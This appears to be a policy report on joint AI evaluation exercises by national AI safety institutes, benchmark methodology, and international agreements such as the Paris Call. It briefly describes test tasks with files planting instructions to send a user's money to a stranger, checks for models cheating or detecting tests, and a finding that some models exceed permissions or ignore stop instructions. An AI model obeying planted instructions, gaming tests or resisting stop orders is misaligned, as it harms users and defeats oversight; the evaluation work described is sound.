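National law can also change a score. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Two institutes could therefore apply the same rule correctly and mark the same answer differently. Reviewers also disagreed about how much detail made an answer dangerous. For one prompt about disabling copyright protection, the models' English and French answers were similar, but only the French reviewer thought the answer gave usable instructions.

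A separate part of the exercise, led by the UK, tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, including Cybench, a public set of 40. This time members agreed on their prompts beforehand and used Inspect to analyse the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their methods.

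### Testing agents together

In the third exercise, in July 2025, all the members except the United States tested agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 160 tasks, which members translated from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an ordinary request led the agent to a file with a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group left out an important detail, such as which of several people with the same name should receive a message, so a safe agent would ask for it.

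UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reported that the agents behaved safely on only about 40% of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. These rates were well below those in the earlier chat tests, but the tasks and models had also changed. The two judge models' ratings differed from human ratings about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.

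The UK led the other part, on hacking. British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 tasks. They started from common settings and varied them one at a time to see which mattered. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score but hardly affected the other's. The affected model is Model E in the full report but Model F in the British summary. One is presumably a slip, but the mismatch would confuse anyone trying to reproduce the finding.

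Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. But the UK institute later showed that higher limits reveal more of what newer models can do, so if the Network had made 2.5 million a standard, it would have become too low. Countries would do better to agree on a method for choosing the limit, such as raising it until scores stop improving.

Faults in the test environment could also make institutes' results differ. The agents ran into bugs, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Other approaches could still have solved those tasks, but two institutes whose copies of a test contained different bugs might get different scores for the same model.

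### Who runs the tests

An institute that has never run a test will find it hard to confirm another's result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada had no documented model runs in any of the three exercises.

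Kenya reviewed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues note that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the institutes best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

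The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run the models. Dividing the work also takes less effort than having ten institutes repeat the same runs. But the institutes found Singapore's six-point error in the first exercise only because three of them had done the same work. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025, so the Network has no public comparison of how its members test the far more capable agents of 2026.

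### Eight agreements and five questions

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their conclusions the following February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, which amount to the following advice for evaluators:

- Decide what the evaluation is for before starting.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
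- Match the setup to the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its normal use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to people who aren't specialists.
- Make the results robust and general, and state their uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

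Few evaluators would object to any of these principles, and the joint exercises had shown the problems that arise when testers neglect some of them. Following the principles is harder than agreeing to them. The US centre endorsed transparent, repeatable evaluations in February, but by June officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports on models.

The members also left five questions open. Three members had published papers on three of the questions by July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers.

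| Open question | Later paper |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators use "risk models", which explain how an ability could lead to real harm? | None |
| What should they prioritise when resources are limited? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, then start with light tests |
| What information should they share? | Canada: as much as possible, except dangerous material |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
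| How should they test whole AI systems, and not just models? | Singapore: build realistic environments and examine how the system reached its result |

### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in time for the Seoul meeting. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the US centre's draft on automated benchmarks, and refers readers to the draft for details on choosing benchmarks, elicitation and writing code. The NIST draft is voluntary, but its ideas could become common practice abroad if evaluators follow the Network's guidance.

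The first of the American draft's three principles for designing a test is comparability. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. By this standard, the American and British SQuAD 2.0 scores were both legitimate but measured different things.

The second principle is external validity. If a company wants to know how a model will serve its customers, the test should resemble customer conversations as closely as is practical. The third is cost control, choosing enough questions and attempts to get a useful answer within the budget. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, which matters most to small institutes.

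The guidance on quality checks is more specific. Evaluators should start with a few small runs, keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or detected that it was being tested. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean that the model is degraded, for example because a hosting company has compressed it to save money.

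The Network recommends splitting a test's questions into separate groups so that testers don't tune their setup to the questions that decide the final score. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. On a test with 285 questions, using 20% for the final result would leave only 57 questions, and a score of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Testers with a small secret set would probably do better to tune on similar public questions and keep the whole secret set for the final score.

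The document does not cover agents in depth, and it leaves out uplift studies, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and advice on building new tests or interpreting results. This excludes much of the work that matters most to national security, including cyber ranges and attempts to jailbreak a model. Without guidance on interpretation, two institutes could follow the document exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

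### Why countries may not accept each other's results

The members want different things from the Network. The UK institute describes its purpose as building trust and supporting adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US centre takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will advocate for American interests. Members can pursue national interests and still agree on how to calculate a standard error. Agreement becomes harder when a result could hurt a country's own companies. In the EU, for example, an evaluation can contribute to a decision to restrict a model, so accepting foreign results could have legal consequences.

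The need to keep test questions secret is another obstacle. If ten institutes share a set and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Institutes could instead keep separate sets and run the same open-weight models on each to measure how much harder one set is than another. A tester can use the same method when replacing old questions with new ones.

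That method works less well across languages. A translation that makes every question slightly harder lowers all the scores but may preserve the ranking of models, whereas one that makes some questions much harder for certain models can change the ranking too. Testers can check for this by using item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty separately in each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) assembled data for this kind of check, including the answers of 102 open models to the same 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages. A government test of a handful of models produces much less data for estimating difficulty.

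### China outside the Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted a mission statement in San Francisco that lists ten members, and China is not one of them. The membership was the same in July 2026. The Network can therefore set common methods for testing Chinese models without the agreement of any Chinese institute.

China spreads its evaluation work across several institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which runs ForesightSafety Bench, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to represent the country in international discussions.

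Beijing-AISI's director, Zeng Yi, co-led a report in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) cites a ForesightSafety Bench finding that some models exceed their permissions or ignore instructions to stop. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance, where the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. Sceptics of voluntary testing in Britain and America ask for much the same.

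The report also cites the UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of what models can do. Citing them is an informal way of accepting a foreign result, and it was possible because the institute had published its work.

Qiao and colleagues also compared how ready 24 countries were to manage the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation, and in checking whether developers keep their commitments. At most seven of the 24 (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

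The report warns readers not to treat the comparison as a ranking. The comparison covers governance in general, so it is only a rough guide to how well a country can test models. It also relies on public information, so a country that did most of its testing in secret could look less prepared than it was.

### The Paris Call

Some governments want to go beyond shared methods. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France did not sign the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

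Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office published a voluntary alternative. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a commitment to safe AI that is "widely available to all". The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

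Six countries and ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised mechanisms for shutting models down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the agreement lacked enforcement power.

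The phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for its next model. The Call also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so two countries could agree on a measurement and still treat the model differently. If a model completes a dangerous attack 40% of the time, a country that restricts models at 30% would restrict it, while a country that restricts them at 50% would allow it to be sold.
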